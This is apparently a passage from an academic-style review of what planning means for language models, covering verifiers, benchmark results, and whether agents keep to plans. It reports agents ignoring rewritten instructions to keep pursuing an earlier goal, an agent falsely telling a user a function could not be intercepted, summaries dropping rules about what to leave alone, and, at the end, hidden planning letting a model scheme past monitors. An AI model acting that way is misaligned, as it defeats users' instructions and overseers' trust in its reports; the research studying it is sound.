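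Gemini 3 Pro often found either a shortest plan or no valid plan. But when each tower had two targets, its valid plans were usually 25–35% longer than necessary, probably because it kept using a method that works when each tower can be cleared separately. It wrote about 47 tokens of reasoning for each action in the shortest plan, which suggests it worked through the towers step by step.

The classical planners solved far fewer of these problems, but they had only 60 seconds each. A planner that guarantees the shortest plan solved almost none of them, though any plan it does return is known to be optimal without a formula. VAL can confirm that Gemini's plan works, but showing that no shorter plan exists requires either a formula for that kind of problem or a search.

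### What a verifier changes

Suppose a language model produces a valid plan in 30% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The probability that ten attempts all fail is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so at least one plan is valid about 97% of the time. Without a verifier, the user has ten plans, about three of them valid, but doesn't know which. With a sound verifier, the user receives a valid plan in that 97% of cases and never receives an invalid one.

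The 97% depends on the attempts being independent. If the model instead always succeeds on three problems in ten and never on the other seven, its average success rate on one attempt is still 0.3, but ten attempts will solve no more problems than one. Real models are somewhere in between, as GPT-4's results with VAL suggest. Feedback helped it solve most of the ordinary problems it had failed, but few of the disguised ones.

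The verifier must also be reliable. If 30 of 100 plans are valid, a verifier that accepts all of them and one in ten of the invalid ones will accept 37 plans, of which seven, or nearly a fifth, are wrong. This is why Kambhampati wants a separate program, rather than the language model itself, to check correctness.

Even a perfect verifier can guarantee only that a plan works for the problem as described. If the bank's machine is described as having cash but is empty, a verified plan will leave Ana without any. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that language models could help write such descriptions, with people checking them, but the guarantee then depends on those people catching the mistakes.

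### Whether the generator plans, or the pair

A verifier only checks plans, so it isn't a planner by itself. Its guarantee that accepted plans are valid doesn't show that the generator is a planner either. A program could try every possible sequence of actions, from shortest to longest, without regard to what the actions do. With a verifier attached, it would be sound and would eventually find a plan for any solvable problem. For Ana's errand, it would try all the shorter sequences, then up to 32,768 sequences of five actions to find the only valid one.

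A language model that needs three or four attempts to produce a valid plan has excluded nearly all possible action sequences before the verifier checks anything. The verifier makes the combined system sound, while the model does most of the work of finding a plan. The classical definition specifies only the problem and what counts as an answer, so it doesn't require dividing the credit between them. By that definition, the model and verifier together are the planner, just as HSP combined an estimate that could be wrong with a search that kept track of real states.

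Kambhampati warns about the "Clever Hans" effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people. If someone keeps correcting a language model until its plan works, he says, the credit belongs to that person. By the same reasoning, some of the credit belongs to VAL when its feedback identifies for GPT-4 which precondition failed at which step. In the test by Corrêa and colleagues, VAL checked one attempt per task and gave no feedback, so the credit for finding the 245 plans belongs entirely to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

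### Programs that are sound by construction

A language model can also write a program that does the planning. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*, Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) had language models write a Python policy for each domain. At every step, the policy receives the current state and a list of the actions possible in it, and selects one. If it selects one that isn't listed, other code replaces it with a random action from the list. The program returns a plan only when it reaches the goal.

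Every plan it returns is therefore valid, even if the policy is bad, so no separate verifier is needed. If Ana's policy chose at random among the possible actions, she would wander between home, the bank and the shop until she happened to come home with the book. The record of her actions would be a valid plan, however long.

The policies that Chen and colleagues tested solved all 90 problems in each of six domains but none in Floortile or Sokoban, for a total of 563 out of 900. LAMA, a classical planner that is both sound and complete, solved 557. Using small practice problems to choose between the policy and a guided search for each domain raised the total to 630. The policies are not guaranteed to finish, and some of their plans in Transport cost up to 100 times as much as LAMA's because they kept undoing earlier actions.

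Language models can instead write the heuristic for a search with such guarantees. On a leaderboard of these heuristics, GPT-5's solved 450 of 720 problems within the usual 30 minutes. When Chen and colleagues disguised the names before a language model wrote the heuristics, the results improved in three domains and worsened in two, so meaningful names did not always help.

In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) argue that the field is moving towards this use of language models, because the resulting planners are more reliable and need little or no further work from the model. Jendrik Seipp, one of the researchers behind the test with 360 problems, similarly said in a talk at ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026) that using a language model as the planner is "still rarely the best choice".

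*Scaling LLM Planning* (Kang, 2025) uses "sound" in a different sense. It tested language models on small workflow problems, such as arranging a business trip, and called a plan sound if someone could carry it out, whether or not it reached the goal. By that definition, "go to the bank" is a sound plan for Ana's errand. In the usual sense, a method is either sound or not, but this definition applies to individual plans, so soundness can be reported as a percentage. On the solvable problems, 91% of the best model's plans were sound, 85% were valid and 69% were optimal.

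### The case for each standard

The best argument for guarantees is that they cover problems nobody has tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68% of the problems overall, but it solved all 45 in Spanner and only 16 of 45 in Rovers, so the average is a poor guide to how it would do in a new domain. A sound planner may fail to find a plan there, but it won't return a faulty one. That guarantee matters most when a mistake would have serious consequences or the plan is too long to check by eye.

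Given enough time, a complete planner can also search all the possible states and show that a problem has no solution. Repeatedly generating and checking plans can't show this, since a later attempt might succeed. Asking the language model whether a problem is solvable isn't reliable, because all the models Kang tested had difficulty recognising unsolvable problems.

The best argument for coverage is that people need a plan they can use today. Bylander's result suggests that even a complete planner will sometimes need more time than anyone has. LAMA is complete, but it failed on 156 of the 360 problems within its limits. Planning researchers have long accepted this trade-off, since they took HSP seriously even though it was not complete. People offer no guarantee either, and 11 participants failed to produce a valid plan for a few blocks.

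I think the lack of a guarantee is a weak objection to a language model whenever a verifier is available, because checking a plan takes little computation compared with finding it.

But someone who types Ana's errand into a chatbot supplies no formal description for a verifier to use, so the only evidence that the plan will work is the model's record on similar requests. Ana may not discover a mistake until she reaches the till.

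## Whether language-model agents hold to plans

An agent that runs Ana's errand for her needs more than a valid plan. It also has to keep to the plan while messages, errors and better-looking offers come in. Bratman's account of what this involves for people translates into behaviour that an experimenter can look for in a program. Suppose the agent is in a simulated town and has written down that it will get cash, buy the book and come home. If it has adopted this plan, one would expect four things:

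1. The plan controls later steps. If someone changed the plan, the agent would do something else.
2. The agent drops incompatible options without weighing them afresh. It turns down a lift that would save five minutes but miss the bank, and it doesn't write a page of reasoning about it.
3. The agent fills in missing means. It works out in time where to get the cash.
4. The agent revises the plan for a good reason and not otherwise. An empty cash machine is a good reason.

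*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which follows Cohen and Levesque, adds that agents track whether their attempts succeed. This agent should therefore check that it has the cash before it leaves the bank. Working out the means to its goal is weak evidence of commitment, since a classical planner does that too. Turning down the lift and revising its plan only for a reason are better evidence, because a program that chose afresh at every step would not reliably do either.

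### Where an agent keeps its plan

Before every action, the software that runs a language-model agent sends the model the conversation so far, including its instructions. A plan can affect the next action only if it is in that text, the agent can look it up, or the model works it out again.

Some agents keep the plan as a task list. In older documentation for its coding agent, Anthropic describes lists for work that needs three or more distinct actions. Each item starts as "pending", changes to "in progress" when work on it begins and ends as "completed". According to *Claude Code's New Task System Explained*, the list used to disappear when the user restarted the program. The newer version saves it in files that other sessions can read. Anthropic now says its newer models track multi-step work without a written list, and it turns the list tools on by default only for Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet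 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models.

Long tasks can outgrow the context window, which is the most text a model can take in at once. The software then usually prompts the model for a summary, deletes the older text and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. *RECAP* (2026) instructs the model to write a summary "for another agent that will resume the original task". Afterwards, the model's input contains the original task, the summary, and the latest action with its result.

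Summaries lose some kinds of instructions more often than others. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents programming tasks with three rules, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one of the rules and the tenth about two. The model writes each summary from the one before, so a rule that has dropped out doesn't come back. In 44 real sessions between people and coding agents, summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent running Ana's errand would probably remember to buy the book, but it might forget that she asked it not to use the machine at the station.

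Compaction hardly changed task scores for the two models with the largest context windows among those that compacted often enough to test. Salle and colleagues think this is because agents can reread their own files to check their progress. In a test of its developers' own product, *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) reports that compaction even raised the success rate on long coding sessions, by 12.3 percentage points.

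### Drift from an assigned goal

Several experiments test whether agents keep to a goal that someone else has given them. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions gave each model one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The models then received news stories and emails arguing for the other goal, but no order to change. All four models drifted to some extent, although the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. The models drifted less when instructed to ignore the other goal completely.

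Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They measured drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*A* − *M*)/*T*,

where *A* is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, *M* is the money in stocks that serve the other goal and *T* is the total budget. An agent with 80% of its budget in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones scores 0.2. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o mini stayed at zero, apart from small fluctuations.

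This shows that the newer models are reliable, but it is weak evidence of commitment. The goal is in the input at every step, so an agent could decide what to do from scratch each time and still never drift from the goal.

The earlier conversation also affects whether a model holds to its goal. In one test, other models took over a conversation in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, although the instructions still gave the original goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it. In another test, models pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote the instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit.

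A change of instructions is an excellent reason to reconsider, so an agent that ignores one fails the fourth test above and is not showing stability. Arike and colleagues found that drift increased along with a tendency to continue patterns in the text. That tendency explains both of these results more simply than a firm intention would.

### Whether agents do what they planned

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three openly available models write a plan and then act freely with the plan in their input. A program checked whether each run included all the planned steps in order, allowing other actions in between. Depending on the model and the task, 12% to 45% of runs passed on household chores in a simulated home, software repair and one set of web-browsing tasks. On a second set of web-browsing tasks, 42% to 68% passed.

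A single missed step fails this check, so longer plans are bound to do worse. If an agent carried out each step in order with probability 0.8, independently of the others, it would complete a five-step plan 33% of the time and a seven-step plan 21% of the time. DeepSeek-V4's pass rate on the household chores was close to these figures, falling from 37% for plans of four or five steps to 21% for plans of six or seven. Gemma 4's fell much further, from 50% to 5%, so longer plans seem to have had much less influence on what that model did.

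The check is also rough. On a scale where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means perfect agreement, its agreement with two human judges was 0.31 and 0.34, and the judges' agreement with each other was only 0.35. The check also counts a sensible change of plan as a failure. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) has criteria closer to Bratman's norm of stability, since they include whether the agent explained its changes and then followed the revised plan.

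Oota and colleagues also compared free action with programs that forced the agent to follow its plan. These are the success rates for DeepSeek-V4 on the household chores:

| Use of a plan | Success rate |
|---|---|
| no written plan | 44% |
| written plan, then free action | 48% |
| program enforces a fixed plan | 56% |
| program runs one step at a time and has the model replan | 63% |
| program divides the task into subgoals and assigns them | 84% |
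| program tries several plans and selects the best result | 92% |

The last method has an advantage because it gets several attempts. A written plan on its own made little difference here. In software repair, it lowered DeepSeek-V4's success rate from 38% to 36% and raised Qwen3.6's from 18% to 22%.

A plan written by people had a clearer effect. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent built on four different models. Its standard instructions set out four stages for fixing a bug: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code and check the change. To measure how closely a run followed them, the researchers used

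compliance = (*C* × *O* × *F*)^(1/3).

*C* is the share of the planned stages that appear in the run, *O* is the share that appear in the right order, and *F* falls below 1 if the agent adds stages of its own. An agent that finds the code, changes it and stops has *C* = 0.5, *O* = 0.5 and *F* = 1, so its compliance is 0.63.

When the researchers removed the plan, all four models fixed fewer bugs. Two of them still went through most of the same stages, presumably because they had learned those stages in training. Leaving out one stage often did more harm than removing the whole plan. The largest drop was for DeepSeek-R1, but in hundreds of these runs it wrote its tool requests in the wrong format, so its results are weak evidence of the missing stage's value.

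Repeating the plan every five steps raised the success rate of all four models, but it made only one of them follow the plan more closely. For the other three, the reminder may have helped by bringing them back to the task. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs and kept more closely to the plan on hard ones. That adjustment looks sensible and suggests that perfect compliance would be a poor target.

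### A decision lost in a summary

In these experiments, the agents were following someone else's goal or a plan that the experimenters had asked for. In *Wait...what was I doing?*, Woolford and Suzuki (2026) studied a decision that an agent reached itself while working. A user had complained that text copied from a terminal window contained stray spaces and line breaks. The agent, built on the model Qwen3.8-27B, found a way to intercept the program's own copying function and wrote in its reasoning that it would do this. The software compacted the agent's history before any of the code had been written. The agent then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the copying function could not be intercepted.

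The researchers restarted the session many times from just before the compaction, changing only what happened to the history.

| What happened to the history | Runs that kept to the decision |
|---|---|
| it stayed complete | 15 of 15 |
| a program kept all the agent's visible messages in order, with a tool for looking up the rest | 24 of 35 |
| the model wrote a summary | 13 of 35 |
| a program kept a digest and the most recent part, with a search tool | 12 of 35 |

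In six of the 15 runs with the complete history, the agent raised the same doubts that ended most of the unsuccessful runs, such as that the interception would be fragile. Each time it settled the doubt in favour of its decision, usually within a step or two. So it sometimes thought about alternatives that Bratman's filter would have ruled out automatically, but it didn't start from scratch.

Woolford and Suzuki suggest the changes of course can be read as reconsideration without a new reason. This fits 13 of the 56 lapses in the table, in which the agent came to prefer something simpler or less fragile although nothing had changed. In 35 others, the agent had come to believe the interception was impossible. Cohen and Levesque's definition allows an agent to drop a goal it believes it can't achieve. These agents had lost knowledge, and giving up was reasonable given what they then believed.

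The summaries may have contributed to the mistake. Of the 35 the model wrote, 26 contained an unqualified claim that the interception was impossible, and some agents later referred to this claim as something they had confirmed themselves. But the agents that received the claim were not clearly more likely to give up. The experiment covers a single decision, which the researchers chose because the agent had abandoned it. The most successful compaction method was also the researchers' own.

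### Whether such agents have intentions

Some writers credit agents with intentions because of the role plans play in them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that agents built on language models have an architecture familiar from everyday psychology, since the software uses the model to form a plan from the agent's beliefs and desires. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) applies Bratman's theory to AI agents and holds that one has to interpret their behaviour through their intent. Arike et al. and Woolford and Suzuki make a weaker claim. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they describe a system as having goals or intentions where this helps to explain its behaviour, without claiming anything about what happens inside it.

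Labelling part of an agent's design "plan" doesn't establish that its contents function as a plan. In the experiments by Oota and colleagues, the plan was in the right place in the input, but on most kinds of task the majority of runs departed from it. The copying decision is better evidence for the functional view. Agents with the complete history kept to the decision every time, while agents that had lost most of the history often read the same code and reached the opposite conclusion. Something in the earlier text therefore kept agents from reversing the decision. It may have been a record of what was possible rather than an intention, and the experiment can't separate the two.

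Other writers deny that language models are agents at all. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) argue that an agent's goals and actions must shape, and be shaped by, its history, abilities and environment, and that language models don't yet meet this standard. A model that can read and write files comes closer than a model on its own, because its changes to the files affect what it does later. But its learned parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so its abilities can adapt only through the text it receives.

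*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the kinds of agency people attribute to them. It argues that even if a model's words refer to things in the world, this wouldn't show that the model uses them intentionally. Evidence about whether a system keeps to its plans can't answer that objection, because a system could keep to them perfectly without meaning anything by them.

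A further objection is that language-model agents lack stable desires and beliefs for intentions to rest on. The takeover experiments support this objection for some models, since Qwen3-235B in effect acquired a goal by reading another model's conversation. They support it much less for GPT-5.1, which returned to the assigned goal. The objection is more serious for Sinhababu, who builds intentions out of desires and beliefs, than for Bratman, who treats intentions as a separate state.

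If there are intentions here, it is unclear what has them, but the network is a poor candidate. The same network may run two agents at once, one trying to buy the last copy of a book for Ana and the other trying to buy it for her neighbour. If both intentions belonged to the network, it would be irrational by Bratman's norm of consistency, although neither agent would be doing anything wrong.

A single conversation is a better candidate for what holds a plan, but a different model can take over the conversation and keep to a decision that the first model made. Woolford and Suzuki had GPT-6.1 Terra take over the Qwen session. It kept to the decision in 14 of 20 runs when it received the agent's earlier messages, and in none of 20 when it received a summary. In neither case could it read the reasoning in which Qwen had stated the decision. The text alone doesn't determine behavior, because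 models that took over the same drifting conversation behaved differently.

That leaves the whole running system, made up of the network, its current input, its files and the software that connects them. This fits the evidence best, but its boundaries are vague. Two sessions that read the same task list might each withdraw cash for the same book, and it would be hard to say whether one agent had made a mistake or two agents had failed to coordinate.

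### When a written list is an adopted plan

The same five lines about banks and bookshops can be a recipe in one system and part of an adopted plan in another. A file of expert advice is normally a recipe. *LH-Bench* (2026) gave agents such a file for turning designs into code. In only seven pairs of runs, the average score on a scale of one to five rose by 0.87 for Codex, 0.15 for Claude Code and 0.05 for Gemini CLI. An agent that ignores the file may do worse work, but it hasn't abandoned a plan it had adopted.

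The standard instructions for fixing bugs also begin as a recipe, and agents don't always adopt them as a plan. When Liu and colleagues told agents to change the code before writing the reproduction test, the model Devstral-small often wrote the test first anyway. Its training seems to have influenced the order more than the instructions did. By contrast, a program that enforces a fixed plan controls every step, but the agent can't revise the plan when circumstances change, such as when a cash machine turns out to be empty.

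A task list functions as an adopted plan if the agent uses it to choose the next step, rules out options that conflict with it, fills in its gaps and changes it when something relevant happens. An experimenter could test this by altering the list halfway through a task. Suppose someone marks "get cash" as completed before Ana's agent has been to the bank. If the agent sets off for the shop, the list is controlling its actions. If it checks, finds that it has no money and corrects the entry, it is using the list and also tracking its own success. If it ignores the mark and goes to the bank, the list is at most a display for the user, and something else keeps the agent on course.

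For newer models that work without a list, that could be the conversation itself. The decision about the copying function was not on a task list, but it still guided the agent for as long as the history stayed complete.

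## Which definitions the arguments about language models assume

Researchers who argue about whether language models plan ask whether a model's plans work, how it arrived at them, or whether it represented a later word before writing it. Each question assumes a definition of planning, and researchers' conclusions sometimes depend on a different definition from the one they state. They seldom ask whether a model keeps to what it has decided.

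### What each side takes planning to be

In their 2023 paper, Valmeekam and colleagues define a plan in the classical way, as a sequence of actions that, "when applied in the initial state", leads to a state where the goal holds. When GPT-4 did badly on problems with disguised names, they concluded that its successes probably came from "pattern matching rather than reasoning". But that difference doesn't matter under the classical definition, because a plan's validity depends only on whether its actions reach the goal, not on how it was found.

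Kambhampati's question is partly about process. He asks whether models can do "principled reasoning", as opposed to giving correct answers "from memory and pattern finding". An earlier version of his essay, on the Communications of the ACM website, has "reasoning" instead of "principled reasoning", which would be easier to satisfy. He places planning under System 2, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for slow, deliberate thinking, and he accepts a shortcut only from someone who can "establish from first principles" that it is correct. He therefore combines psychology's interest in process with classical AI's standard of correctness. Simon and Newell did not require that standard, since they still called it problem solving when the people they studied searched a little, relied on rules of thumb and sometimes failed.

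Corrêa and colleagues judge language models by the plans they produce, counting a problem as solved if VAL accepts the plan. They grant that language models are neither sound nor complete. Yet they hold that doing well across such varied problems "signals genuine reasoning ability", which is again a claim about the process that produces the plans.

For researchers who look inside networks, planning requires the model to represent a future word. Hanna and Ameisen start from a definition closer to the one in classical AI, in which planning is reasoning about which actions to take, and in what order, to achieve a goal. They complain that most earlier work on hidden planning looked for "evidence of a goal, not goal-oriented reasoning". Their own test is stricter because the represented word has to influence the words before it, but the model doesn't have to consider different ways of reaching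 that word.

They did rule out one simple explanation of their results, that the feature for "accountant" favours "an" directly. When they boosted that feature while holding the others fixed, the effect was much weaker, so it normally acts through other features that select the article. Such an intermediate step still falls far short of reasoning about which actions to take.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* has a similar gap between its introduction, which describes planning as "intentional processes" that guide the writing towards a goal, and its formal definition, which requires only a feature that encodes a later word and influences earlier ones. Ma and Rui are more careful with their terms. They call a rhyme that can be read from a representation "planning-compatible", and speak of a planning site only where changing the representation changes the rhyme. At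 the other extreme, *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) adopts the view that training a model to predict the next token already trains it to plan "at the sequence level", so in that sense developers train every such model to plan.

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, studied whether step-by-step instructions from language models help people answer questions. They quote the classical definition from Valmeekam and colleagues and apply it to advice. The start state is a question (such as where the first tsar was born), the goal is a quick and correct answer, and an action might be "Find the first tsar". They examined 100 failed attempts by people and by a language-model agent, and found that the steps were often correct but the person or agent had carried them out badly. This can't happen in a classical problem,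 because the description of each action fixes its effect. The plans in this study are closer to Agre and Chapman's directions to the subway, which relied on the reader to work out what they meant.

Liu and colleagues cite Bratman for their broad definition of planning, "reasoning about what to do". But the design they describe uses tree search and has no module for keeping to a decision when another option appears.

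| Text | Starts from | Process | Product | Good if | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valmeekam and colleagues | start state, actions, goal | any, by the definition; reasoning, in the conclusions | sequence of actions | it reaches the goal | no |
| Kambhampati | knowledge of actions, and a goal | principled reasoning | plan ready to carry out | it is correct and the planner can establish this | no |
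| Corrêa and colleagues | problem in PDDL | any, though success is a sign of reasoning | sequence of actions | VAL accepts it | no |
| Hanna and Ameisen | a prompt | a represented word shapes earlier words | text | it leads up to that word | no |
| Balepur and colleagues | a question | any | steps of advice | people answer correctly and quickly | no |
| Liu and colleagues | not stated | reasoning about what to do | not stated | not stated | only through the reference to Bratman |

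### "It has no guarantee, so it does not plan"

In a position paper that recommends pairing language models with verifiers, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) write that the models "can neither guarantee correct generation nor correct verification of plans", and ask why, given this, so many papers claim that models can plan. But the lack of a guarantee conflicts with those claims only if the definition of planning requires soundness, meaning that every plan the planner could produce would be valid.

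If planning requires a guarantee of correct plans, then people don't plan. Some of the people Valmeekam and colleagues tested failed on problems with only a few blocks, and the rest would presumably fail on a harder problem. Someone choosing software to control a spacecraft might accept this requirement, because a planner without a guarantee could be useless for that purpose. Newell and Simon could not accept it, because they wanted a theory that reproduces people's errors. Bratman could not accept it either, because he allows an adopted plan to rest on a false belief.

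The premise also allows no credit for a plan that is nearly right. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4's Blocksworld plans to LPG, a planner that repairs flawed plans. LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps starting from GPT-4's plans, compared with 15.8 from an empty plan and 20.1 from a random one. About a third of GPT-4's plans were already valid, which explains some of the saving. When the problems used misleading names, starting from GPT-4's plans saved no search steps compared with starting from an empty plan.

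Kambhampati could use a better premise, that a planner must be able to tell whether its plan works. People who make mistakes but can find them would then count as planners. People meet this standard imperfectly, though. When Valmeekam and colleagues showed GPT-4's suggestions to 48 people, two submitted a wrong suggestion as their own plan. Experiments can test whether language models meet the standard, and the ones Kambhampati cites tested GPT-4 and other models of its time.

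The position paper's argument about time is that a model spends the same time on each token, even on the kinds of question that no method can always settle, such as whether a theorem follows from some statements in first-order logic. This argument, too, supports a conclusion about planning only if one adds that planning takes longer on harder problems. Ana would then not be planning when she simply remembers last Saturday's trip, and Kambhampati would probably accept that.

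Maar and colleagues grant that the argument applies to planning inside a network, but reply that a model could still plan with simple heuristics, much as people with limited planning abilities plan ahead when they speak. In effect, they reject the demand for principled reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning when Corrêa and colleagues disguised the names, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. Kambhampati and colleagues had anticipated this kind of case, objecting that training on step-by-step text changes the nature of the training. Such a change may explain why a model takes longer on hard problems, but it doesn't show that the extra work isn't planning.

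### "It outputs valid plans, so it plans"

Corrêa and colleagues conclude from their results that the best language models "might finally be able to plan". If producing valid plans were enough to justify that conclusion, a lookup table that listed a valid plan for each of their 360 problems would also be planning. It would score 360, well above Gemini 3.1 Pro and every classical planner.

For Ana's town, a table with an entry for each pair of start and end states would have only 12 × 12 = 144 entries, some of them marked "no plan". The table would be sound, and complete for those problems, so adding a guarantee to the definition doesn't exclude it. Kambhampati needs a requirement about process because only that would exclude the table.

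The classical AI definition doesn't mention process, so a researcher who uses it can count the table as a planner, though a very limited one. A psychologist studying how people solve the Tower of Hanoi can't, because someone who recites the seven moves from memory hasn't worked anything out.

Corrêa and colleagues have evidence beyond the score. Their problems were new, and some were so large that nobody could have stored a plan for every possible arrangement. This is a reasonable way to support a claim about process without making process part of the definition.

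It leaves open which process the model used. In Blocksworld, Gemini's written reasoning often followed a well-known strategy of putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks. A model that does this isn't looking up an answer, but it doesn't need to search for one either. Kambhampati admits that it is hard to tell whether a system, or a person, is memorising or solving a problem.

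A single score also treats planning as one ability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, keep the classical definition but question this assumption. They gave open models with up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions of eight kinds, such as whether an action is possible now, what state follows it and whether a given state is reachable at all. The statistical description that best balanced accuracy and simplicity had two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and gave the probability of a correct answer as

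*p* = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂).

Here *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the question's demands on each ability, and σ converts each difference into a probability. If the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the model answers correctly only 18% of the time, so strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other.

One ability is reasoning about single steps, such as knowing that Ana can't buy the book without cash. The other is reasoning about the problem as a whole, such as knowing that every successful trip includes getting cash. Using larger models and having models write out their reasoning improved the first ability but did little for the second. On this evidence, a small model could have part of what planning requires and lack the rest, and a yes-or-no answer about whether it can plan would hide that.

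### "It represents the rhyme, so it plans"

This conclusion depends on treating writing as the model's way of acting, so that its goal can be a line with a certain last word. Lindsey and colleagues do this when they describe Claude 3.5 Haiku as "working backwards from goal states". A classical AI researcher could also accept this, taking the goal to be a second line that makes sense and rhymes.

The lines of a couplet have to rhyme. When Lindsey and colleagues steered the model towards "green", it wrote lines that made sense but didn't rhyme. These lines count as planned by the represented-word criterion, just as the original ones do, but they are invalid plans for a couplet by the classical definition.

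When experimenters nudge a model towards a wrong answer, it often writes an explanation that leads up to that answer. Maar and colleagues treat this as evidence of implicit planning because the answer shapes the explanation. But if a user wanted the right answer, this kind of planning would take the model further from the user's goal.

Any conclusion about goals in the world requires the further assumption that the represented words track things that actions change, such as whether Ana has cash. The rhyming experiments don't test this assumption and weren't meant to.

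### Five cases

Suppose Ana worked out her trip on Friday and is now on her way to the bank. The lookup table contains correct plans for a set of solved problems. The game agent is the Sokoban player that Bush and colleagues studied, and the language-model agent is running Ana's errand from a task list it wrote.

| Planning is... | Classical planner | Lookup table | Ana | Model-free game agent | Language-model agent |
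|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| finding a valid plan | yes | yes, for problems in the table | yes | yes, if its moves count as a plan | yes, if the list works |
| finding one with a guarantee of validity | yes, if sound | yes | no | no | no, unless a verifier checks the list |
| working out the steps before acting | yes | no | yes | probably | depends how it wrote the list |
| committing oneself to a course of action | no | no | yes | no clear evidence | yes, if it keeps to the list and revises it for good reasons |
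| using a world model to choose actions | yes | no | yes, if she predicted the outcomes | perhaps, if it learned one | unknown |
| representing a future that shapes earlier steps | depends on the method | no | yes | yes | unknown without looking inside |

The lookup table satisfies only the two definitions that ignore process. It fails the last one because changing the final step of a stored plan would not change the earlier steps. Ana fails only the definition that requires a guarantee. Since she is clearly planning, this is a good reason to treat soundness as a virtue of some planners rather than as part of the definition.

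Whether the language-model agent counts as planning under each definition depends on details that a task list doesn't show. Huang and colleagues gave some of their models an agent program that kept four files, which listed states still to explore, states already visited, dead ends and possible answers. An agent that really follows such files is searching, whatever happens inside its network. Yet for seven of the eight models that could run the program properly, using it was no more accurate overall than ordinary written reasoning. An agent can therefore come closer to the psychologist's idea of planning without solving more problems.

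The files also differ from an adopted plan, although both are lists. An entry in the file of states to explore is an option the agent may never take, whereas an entry on a task list, such as "get cash", is something the agent is supposed to do.

### How far the classical conception reaches

Researchers who test language models on planning problems mostly use the classical conception of planning, from which they take their problems, their verifier and usually their stated definition. When they interpret the scores, those on both sides of the argument switch to the psychological conception and consider how the model produced a valid plan. Valmeekam and colleagues attribute GPT-4's successes to pattern matching, while Corrêa and colleagues see Gemini's as a sign of reasoning.

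The arguments about language models hardly mention commitment. Kambhampati and colleagues come close when they say that people have "no intention of actually executing" abstract wedding plans, but they are objecting that such plans leave out too much to work. An agent could be fully committed to a plan with the same gaps. They also accuse the builders of language-model agents of confusing "acting" with "planning", because being able to use a tool doesn't guarantee that a series of actions will reach a goal. Bratman would add that an agent may abandon an excellent plan halfway.

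Some evidence counts against this reading. Valmeekam and colleagues write in their introduction that researchers have generally studied planning as "an inference on world and reward models", and they allow its product to be a policy. If that is their definition, it included process from the start, and their remark about pattern matching does not change what they mean by planning. However, the formal statement later in the paper leaves process out, and Balepur and colleagues quote that version.

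The research on rhymes is a larger exception, because the goals it studies are words and it tests for causes inside a network. Hanna and Ameisen's opening definition would suit a classical planner, but none of their experiments measures whether a sequence of actions changes the world as required.

Jacopin uses the word "commitment" for a decision that a network makes in its early layers and that no later layer corrects, even when it is wrong. Jacopin found the same pattern when models recalled facts, so it isn't specific to planning. It also lacks half of what Bratman means by commitment, because he thinks an intention should give way to a good reason, whereas nothing later corrects the network's decision.

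Hanna and Ameisen also mention the risk that hidden planning could let a model scheme without alerting the people or programs that monitor it. A scheme that lasted beyond a single line of text would require the model to keep an aim while other things happened, which is close to what Bratman means by an intention. Their experiments test for planning a few words ahead and were not designed to detect that. Studies of whether agents keep to their plans come closer to testing it, though most of them measure whether the agent stays on course rather than whether it plans.
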